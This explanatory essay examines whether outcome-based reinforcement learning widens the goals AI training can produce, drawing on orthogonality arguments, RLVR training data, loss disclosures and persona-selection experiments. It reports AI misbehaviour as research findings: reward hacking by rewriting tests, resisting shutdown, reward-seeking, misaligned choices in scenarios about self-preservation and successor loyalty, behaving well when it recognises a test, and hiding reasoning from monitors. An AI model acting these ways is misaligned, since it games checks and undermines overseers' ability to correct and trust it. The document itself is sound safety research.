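# Does reinforcement learning on outcomes widen the range of goals AI training can produce?

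## The question: which goals could training actually produce?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Since 2024, a growing part of this second stage has been outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the result of an attempt, whatever steps led to it. A program checks the result by running the model's code or comparing its answer with a key, and training then makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

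Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't require examples of how a person would do the task. Some researchers therefore expect it to weaken the influence of human text on a model's motives and to produce goals that imitating people never would. Others expect the human-like motives a model learns from that text to persist. They disagree about which goals a capable AI could end up with under the methods companies actually use, and about whether rewarding outcomes widens that range.

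### Possible minds and buildable minds

Philosophers took up a more abstract version of the question first. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and by a final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a very intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allowed some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

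This is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong separated the question of whether an agent with a given goal could exist in theory from the question of whether people could build it. He argued that such an agent could exist in theory by imagining a reward signal attached to any measurable goal and given to an idealized reward maximizer with unlimited computing power.

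Armstrong conceded that he had no proof of the thesis for agents that people could build, and he defended a weaker claim, that high intelligence by itself constrains final goals very little. He argued that people already have a vast range of motives, and that designers could copy one of them into a machine and then use reinforcement to make it more extreme ("reward the saint for ever-more saintly behaviour"). Companies now make AI systems in roughly this way, with a human starting point and reinforcement in a chosen direction. But Armstrong also expected any real team, with its particular methods, to aim for a narrow range of goals, and he thought the thesis was useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

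The orthogonality thesis could be true even if every system that present methods can produce has one of a handful of goals. Armstrong named two ways the practical claim could fail. Under "Incompleteness", there are whole categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by people can have. Under "Convergence", all such superintelligences end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of human motives. He thought Convergence was very unlikely and Incompleteness somewhat less unlikely.

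Writers often treat the theoretical claim as if it established the practical one. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds this ambiguity in Armstrong's own paper, and adds that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which would make well-aimed AI extremely unlikely. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong showed that. How goals correlate with training methods is an empirical question.

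### What counts as a goal

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes a test from the psychologist William James (1890). Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, and if a card blocks them, they press against the card. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet, but if a wall goes up between them, he climbs it. For Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed". Armstrong's working definition is close to this: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A goal, then, is what a system keeps steering toward when circumstances, obstacles and means change.

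That definition is based only on behavior. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, base theirs on what the network represents internally. They say a system plans toward internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence and predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose plans that it predicts will lead to some favored subset of outcomes. Their definition could distinguish two systems that have behaved alike in every test so far, but it is much harder to check. They call the extent to which existing systems plan in this way an important open question.

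*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a problem for both approaches, which is how to tell a goal from a more finely specified version of it. "Write working code" and "write working code when someone will run it" fit most of the same evidence. The paper concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If so, there is no absolute count of the goals a training method can produce, but researchers can still compare models. They can put two models through the same changed circumstances, described at the same level of detail, and see whether the models steer toward different things.

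### One bug, four kinds of change

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a program that crashes on leap days. Last year's version could not find the fault, but this year's has gained the ability to trace it through three files.

Or perhaps both versions can find the cause of the crash, but the new one uses a new strategy. The old one read the code line by line, while the new one reruns earlier versions of the program until it finds the change that introduced the crash. Rewriting the failing test so that it passes is also a new strategy, and if it happens in training, it is reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend).

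None of this settles which goal the assistant is pursuing. To find out, someone has to put it in a situation where the possible goals lead to different actions. For example, a tester could tell the assistant that a test is wrong and that a correct program should fail it. If the assistant is aiming for a working program, it will leave the test failing and report why, but if it is aiming for passing tests, it will find a way to make them pass. If this year's version makes the tests pass across many such variations and last year's did not, this year's version has a new goal.

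The training target is part of the developers' setup, so it can change without changing the assistant's goal. For example, developers might stop rewarding patches that human raters like and start rewarding patches that pass the tests. This may only give the assistant more practice at writing working code. The goal may also change while the target stays the same, since several goals can earn the same reward.

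Alarming behavior is a poor guide to which goal training has produced. Bostrom pointed out that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. An assistant that resists being switched off while repairing a program may be trying to make the program work, to pass the tests, or to achieve something unrelated to either.

### Reachable goals

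Take a training method $M$ and a budget $B$. Let $c$ stand for a setup: a choice of data, reward and environment that the method allows and the budget covers. Let $p(g \mid c)$ be the probability that this setup produces a capable system with goal $g$. It is a probability because random starting weights and random sampling can send two runs of one recipe to different places. The reachable goals are then

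$$R(M,B) = \{\, g : p(g \mid c) > \varepsilon \text{ for some affordable } c \,\}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold that excludes freak results. The budget has to be in the definition. The forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* treats full orthogonality as one end of a tradeoff, at a prohibitive price, with different architectures at different points along the curve. A goal that is out of reach for a million dollars may be within reach for a billion.

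"Widening" can mean increasing either deliberate reach or accidental spread. Deliberate reach is the set of goals $g$ that developers could instill if they tried, because they can find a setup $c$ that makes $p(g \mid c)$ high. Accidental spread is the set of other goals that still have a real chance of emerging when developers choose a setup with one goal in mind.

The range of goals that developers can deliberately produce can grow without the range of unintended goals growing too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models at OpenAI for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behavior improved on dozens of benchmarks, and the gains extended beyond the domains used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. A trait is not quite a goal, and benchmarks do not measure the range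 of goals that training can produce. But to the extent that the method works, developers can produce the traits they want more reliably than before, and nothing in the result suggests that the method also produces more unintended goals.

Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and others that illustrates accidental spread without added reach. An agent in a simple game earned reward for opening boxes, and each box used up one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it still collected keys competently, though most were useless. The shortage of keys during training had let a second goal, collecting keys, fit the same reward. Deliberate reach was no larger than before, because anyone who wanted a key collector could have rewarded key collecting all along.

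### How developers train a language model

Pretraining produces a base model, which learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. Doing this well requires learning about people's goals as well as grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which David has to decide whether to recommend an ex-colleague for a job that he wants himself. To continue the story, the model has to represent what both of them want. The paper argues that models learn in this way to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects from them. The model both learns from human text and is graded against it, because the right answer is whatever the writer wrote next.

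Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, but the text is now example requests with good responses. People wrote most of the early examples. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later recipes, used about 10,000, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other language models. The human data at this stage consists of demonstrations, and in recipes like Tülu 3 much of it comes indirectly, through other models.

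In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one, instead of writing the responses themselves. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

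Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that judgment with an automatic check. The model $\pi$ receives a task $x$ from a collection $D$ and produces an attempt $y$, and a verifier $V$ returns 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the model to raise its average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,V(x,y)\,]$$

The formula includes no human-written solution, and nobody has to label the intermediate steps. RLVR is one of several kinds of outcome-based training. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), "outcome-based" describes where the reward is applied, not what judges the outcome, which may be an answer key, a program or another model.

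Human data still enters RLVR through the base model, the tasks and the answer keys. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes an ideal case in which people only prepare questions and answers, but adds that in practice developers often have to fine-tune the model on worked reasoning first. Even that reasoning need not come from people. For R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model of 2025, Lambert reports more than 100,000 such samples, which DeepSeek drew from an earlier reinforcement learning run and filtered heavily. DeepSeek then ran RLVR at large scale, fine-tuned on about 800,000 further samples, and finished with a mixture of verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models. Because real recipes interleave the stages, it is rarely possible to tell which stage gave a finished model a goal.

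### The widening argument

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has made an especially blunt case that outcomes will displace human motives. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), sees only two workable explanations for an AI that accomplishes impressive things. Either it imitates skilled humans, and picks up their ordinary restraint along with their skill, or it searches for actions that bring about some result, and restraint is then something its designers must add. If a language model went on learning for long enough from a fixed objective, with no new human input, he expects that the influence of pretraining would get "diluted away". Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in that way at all, and credits almost all of their present ability to imitation. People who expect more from reinforcement learning can still take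 over the core of his reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Pretraining on human text ties a model's goals to human ones.
2. Outcome rewards carry no such tie. Any motive that leads to a passing result earns the same reward.
3. Outcome rewards make up a growing share of training.
4. So more goals become reachable.

We would have evidence that human text constrains a model's goals if developers could change those goals by changing only the pretraining data, or if models had quirks that match characters in books and that no later training rewarded. Marks and colleagues say that behavior extremely unlike that of any real person or fictional character would be evidence against such a constraint. Even if the constraint exists, it might allow a wide range of goals. Armstrong's catalog of human motives runs from religious saints to serial killers, so a model could stay well inside the human range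 and still have terrible goals.

The best way to test whether outcome rewards lack a tie to human motives is to train two copies of one base model, one on human ratings and the other on automatic checks. If the second copy drifts further from human motives, that supports the premise that the tie is missing. The premise is weaker if reinforcement learning mostly brings out behavior already in the base model, because the tie would then come back through that model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes an open dispute over whether reinforcement learning works this way. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) stays within the bounds of the base model, and Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards can improve mathematical reasoning, while other work reports new strategies after long enough training. These results concern abilities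 and strategies, so applying them to goals takes a further argument.

The obvious evidence for the growing share is computing budgets. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) presented an estimate that everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, takes most of the training compute at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. But compute is an imperfect measure, because Lambert notes that much of it goes into long attempts, grading and monitoring, which can grow without changing the model any more than before. How much training changes a model's behavior would be better evidence either way.

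The conclusion that outcome training widens the range of goals needs separate support, because training could shift the range without widening it. If outcome training removed every human-like motive and left all models reward-seeking (choosing actions according to what they believe their grader rewards), accidental spread might even shrink. Evidence of greater reach would be a goal that developers can instill with outcome rewards but not, on the same budget, with demonstrations and ratings. Evidence of greater spread would be repeated runs of one recipe producing more goals when outcome rewards are added. If models gained abilities and strategies but pursued the same goals as before, that would count against both. So far, Marks and colleagues offer only an informal impression. They did not find human-like personas becoming a worse guide to how AI assistants behave during 2025, as post-training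 scaled up substantially, but they think it plausible that this will change.

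## How far training has shifted toward outcomes, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, with one attempt at each, while its general-purpose model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, also reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI did not publish the details of o1's training, so outsiders could not tell how much human-written reasoning had gone into the model before reinforcement learning.

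### From a base model straight to rewards

DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper also describes R1-Zero, an experiment in training without human demonstrations. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason before answering.

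DeepSeek used fixed rules to calculate the reward. It checked mathematics answers against an answer key, ran tests on programming solutions, and gave some extra reward for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. It chose not to train a reward model, partly because it expected the model being trained to learn to exploit one during large-scale reinforcement learning.

For each question the model wrote a group of $G$ attempts, and the rules gave attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

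$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The model learns nothing from a question when every attempt in the group earns the same reward. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

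R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0%, which was close to o1's. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one. The version of the paper that *Nature* published later in 2025 reports 77.9% for single attempts. It also reports that the run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

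R1-Zero itself generated the reasoning that DeepSeek rewarded, and some of it was hard to read because the model mixed languages. The run is good evidence that developers can drop demonstrations and preference ratings from the second stage of training and still get a strong reasoner. DeepSeek's headline tests covered mathematics, programming and science, so they don't provide evidence about goals.

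### How large reinforcement learning is beside pretraining

DeepSeek put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run at about 101,000 GPU hours. Pretraining the base model had taken about 2.66 million GPU hours on the same type of chip, so the reinforcement learning used roughly 4% as much chip time.

xAI claimed far more for Grok 4 in July 2025. It said that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That is a claim about compute, and the announcement gave no count of operations for either stage. An outsider's estimate in the forum discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* is a little lower, with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards having "almost" caught up with pretraining in Grok 4.

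In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that its compute budget for post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of its budget for pretraining. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, said that post-training its coding model Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pretraining the base model. It also said that it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model as before. Both companies' comparisons with pretraining cover all post-training, which can include fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

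None of these figures measures tokens, and they don't form a trend line. The ratio also depends on the size of the base model, since a company that starts with a small one can pass 100% with a reinforcement learning run that would be small compared with a frontier model's pretraining. Still, developers were reporting ratios of a few percent at the start of 2025 and 100% or more within about a year. Lambert's 2026 estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic use most of their training compute after pretraining is consistent with this increase.

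### The same loss, a much higher score

In late 2026 both companies published a different kind of evidence, comparing what pretraining achieved with what the finished models could do. The measure of pretraining is its loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Then do the same for every token in a test set and average the results:

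$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 40%.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's losses and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. He also compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*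 (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within a company. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. For scale, the gap between Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and the strongest model it was using internally that November is 16.4 points. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities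 but no ceiling.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the improvement between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. "Much" is about right, because the improvement reflects everything done after pretraining, including any fine-tuning, as well as the extra time o1 and o3 spend reasoning during the tests. Reinforcement learning taught them to use that time well, but GPT-4o answered without that extra time.

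The loss figures also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it would distort comparisons with GPT-4 more than the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. He also reports that OpenAI's test set is small and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The test set comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and two base models that predict code equally well may have absorbed human motives to different degrees. Equal losses therefore don't establish that GPT-4o and o3 started with the same human-data anchor.

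### Pretraining has sped up as well

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that almost all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining began to contribute more in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the evaluation organization METR, fit two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss fell too, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. So reinforcement learning has grown very large, but the base models it starts from are also improving quickly.

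This makes it harder to credit recent gains to one stage. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and labs turned toward reinforcement learning. According to a later comment in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The comment suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both jumps and reached Anthropic later. This explanation fits OpenAI's flat losses well but fits Anthropic less well, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 points over its predecessor at the same loss in early 2025, and Anthropic's pretraining was also improving by the spring of 2026.

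### Would a cap on pretraining push developers toward rewards?

Pachocki published the losses to propose that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a stated milestone. According to 机器之心's account of the case, loss is useful for this because it sums up broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before the potentially risky reinforcement learning stage begins.

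Kaplan objects that the limit would miss the gains in the table, and would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. He also worries that capping pretraining would give companies a reason to take smaller, cheaper base models and apply very intense reinforcement learning to them, perhaps even slipping ordinary next-token prediction into that stage.

He thinks this could be the more dangerous route, for two reasons that 机器之心 sets out. First, stronger base models seem to generalize better from alignment training. Anthropic put four models through the same post-training process and ran an automated audit for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better. Scores improved with base model strength: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Second, Anthropic trains in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and intense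 optimization can amplify a reward mistake in even one of them into misaligned or score-seeking behavior. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan calls the audit results preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also scored highest on awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well because it recognized the test. The audit compared different base models under the same post-training, so it bears on whether stronger pretraining helps. Testing the second half of the worry would require comparing different amounts of reinforcement learning on one base model, which the audit did not do.

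Kaplan also concedes that further pretraining could make models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that models can do more without visible reasoning as their loss falls, and Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its visible reasoning better than earlier models. But he expects pretraining to improve the models that do the monitoring too, and on balance he considers it riskier to cap pretraining alone.

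The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had judged the cap more favorably two days earlier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support it as it stands, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. They agree that it leaves a large gap, because they think present base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems under the cap. Developers could also game the measure, they point out, since a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues treat the gap as a reason to add limits on later training, but Kaplan argues that until someone adds them, the cap itself changes what companies do. If he is right, the cap would lead to systems with less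 pretraining on human text and more optimization for outcomes, which is the kind of system the widening argument is about.

### Why compute share says little about goals

The share of training compute a developer spends on reinforcement learning doesn't measure how far its model's goals have shifted, partly because the term covers training for different purposes. Kaplan describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. Some of that compute may strengthen human-like motives.

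Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model learns. In pretraining, every token comes with a correct answer. In R1-Zero's training, an attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens, but its answer was graded only once, which gave at most one bit of information. The 5.3 million attempts therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, compared with a pretraining corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens. The effect on goals could still be large, because a few bits can be enough to choose between two motives that the base model already contains.

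How common a motive becomes during training depends mostly on whether it affects the chance of passing. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts come from an unwanted motive. A simple training rule keeps the attempts that pass and teaches the model to reproduce the mix of motives among them. If attempts from the unwanted motive pass 60% of the time and the rest pass 50% of the time, the odds of the unwanted motive grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, and it accounts for most attempts after 26 rounds. If both kinds pass equally often, its share stays at 1% on average, no matter how many rounds the developer runs.

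Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo and OpenAI found signs that reward-seeking grew over one training run, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

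## How pretraining on human text anchors a model's goals

If outcome rewards mostly choose among motives that a base model already contains, it matters which motives pretraining puts there and how hard it is for later training to move the model away from them. The persona selection model is the fullest account of how human text could anchor a model's goals. Marks and colleagues, who published it in February 2026, present it as a synthesis of ideas that other researchers had discussed for years.

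### From many characters to one

A base model can serve as a crude assistant. A developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model continues it. The developer may also put sample conversations before the opening in which the assistant was helpful (Askell and colleagues used fourteen in 2021). This text makes helpful replies the most likely continuation without changing the model.

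Post-training makes the choice of character more lasting. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining leaves a model with many hypotheses about what "the Assistant" in such a dialogue is like: it might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, then works as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted the response gain weight and hypotheses that predicted something else lose it. For a hypothesis $h$, this is Bayes' rule:

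$$P(h \mid x,y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x,h)$$

Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It then began answering unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century, for example giving the number of US states as 38. To see how this could happen, suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is a 19th-century writer, and that such a writer is 500 times as likely as anyone else to use the old names. One example raises the odds to 1 to 2, and a second, independent example raises them to 250 to 1. Real training moves in smaller steps, but it can teach a model what kind of person is speaking when the developer meant to teach only a way of speaking. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for broad misbehavior after narrow training.

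The theory allows for new abilities. No character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it, and the model then treats it as something the Assistant knows. The theory also doesn't require a single, fixed Assistant. A range of possible Assistants remains after training, and the conversation can shift the model among them. This is how Marks and colleagues explain attacks that fill a prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests.

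### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Taken literally, the formula treats post-training as probabilistic conditioning. The model would still only predict text, and training would change only the probabilities it assigns to the characters who might be writing. This would strictly limit the goals training could produce. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so training could make a rare character more likely but could not add one that pretraining had left out.

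Even then, the limit would lie far outside ordinary human motives, because pretraining ties a model to whatever people have written about, including machines and other agents with no human motives. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a sentence in Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in discussions of AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded that goal, and think the model drew on familiar depictions of AI.

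Marks and colleagues consider the strict version too strong, and their best evidence is a coin-flip test. They wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly prefers to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue writing as the user. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%.

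They repeated the test with 50 prompts, covering every pairing of five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, with heads and tails both ways round. The post-trained model consistently rated the outcome it preferred as more likely, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. A pure predictor has no obvious reason to expect a user's coin to land the way the Assistant would like, so post-training had evidently done more than choose the character who speaks in the Assistant's turn.

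The researcher Clément Dumas suggests that Claude's persona steers the text toward the outcome it prefers, even outside its own turn. Marks and colleagues also consider that the persona's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict stories in which the Assistant gets the outcome it prefers. The test can't tell which explanation is right. But the preferences that appeared outside the Assistant's turn were the Assistant's own, so the result is poor evidence for a second, hidden set of goals.

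### What post-training reuses

If post-training mostly selects a character, the finished model should use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for people in stories. Researchers check this with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into "features" that each tend to respond to one concept. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version too. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for inner conflict that was active both when the model faced an ethical dilemma and when it read about characters facing one. A feature for panic in Claude 3.5 Haiku responded both to threats to shut the model down and to descriptions of panicking people.

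Some of these features influence behavior. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened features for sycophancy or secrecy, which activate when people show those traits in ordinary text, the Assistant became sycophantic or secretive. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the character the model is playing is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

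Marks and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may overlook features that post-training built from scratch, because features carried over from pretraining may be easier to recognize. Some features are new. They made up less than 1% of the total in one study, and across such studies they often concern refusals or the markers that divide a dialogue into turns. We can't infer much about goals directly from either the reuse of features or the small share of new ones. A network could use a human concept of deception to pursue a goal no person has, and the mechanism that selected the goal might be very small.

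### Changing the text changes the behavior

An experiment on the pretraining data gives stronger evidence because it can show cause and effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining documents. For the third and fourth, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

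They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its own successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action was always something, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help with many different aims. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

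| Training text about AI | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test because it uses scenarios the documents did not cover. The researchers had generated thousands of documents for each scenario in the first column, so a model could do well there by repeating a choice it had read about many times. Stories of well-behaved AI helped just as much in the second column, but the harm from stories of badly behaved AI did not appear there.

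The benefit also lasted through a conventional second stage, in which all four models trained on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, even though it had been worse before this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target.

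Developers can set this part of the anchor late in pretraining, with little extra training. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. This widens the range of goals developers can produce deliberately, since they can shift a model's dispositions by writing about the character they want. Other language models wrote the synthetic documents, so the text that sets the anchor doesn't have to come from people.

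Tice and colleagues showed that pretraining's effects on behavior can persist through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They did not try reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so their result doesn't show whether the effects would also persist through a large run of outcome rewards. Picking one of two written options is also a weak test of whether a model has a goal, because it measures what the model predicts an AI assistant would do. A small model may predict good conduct without pursuing any goal when it meets obstacles.

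### Reward models have anchors too

Preference training gives pretraining a second way to influence goals, because developers normally build the reward model from another language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" in 54 variations and had each model score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as the answer.

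Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, which psychologists group under "agency", while Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, or "communion". On average, five of the Gemma models' top ten answers were communion words and none were agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama base models assigned to these words before any preference training.

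To rule out differences in training, they built new reward models from both families with identical preference data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, then narrowed until about a third of the way through, when it stopped closing. Across runs of different sizes, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that much data did not close the gap between either family and reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's pair of reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

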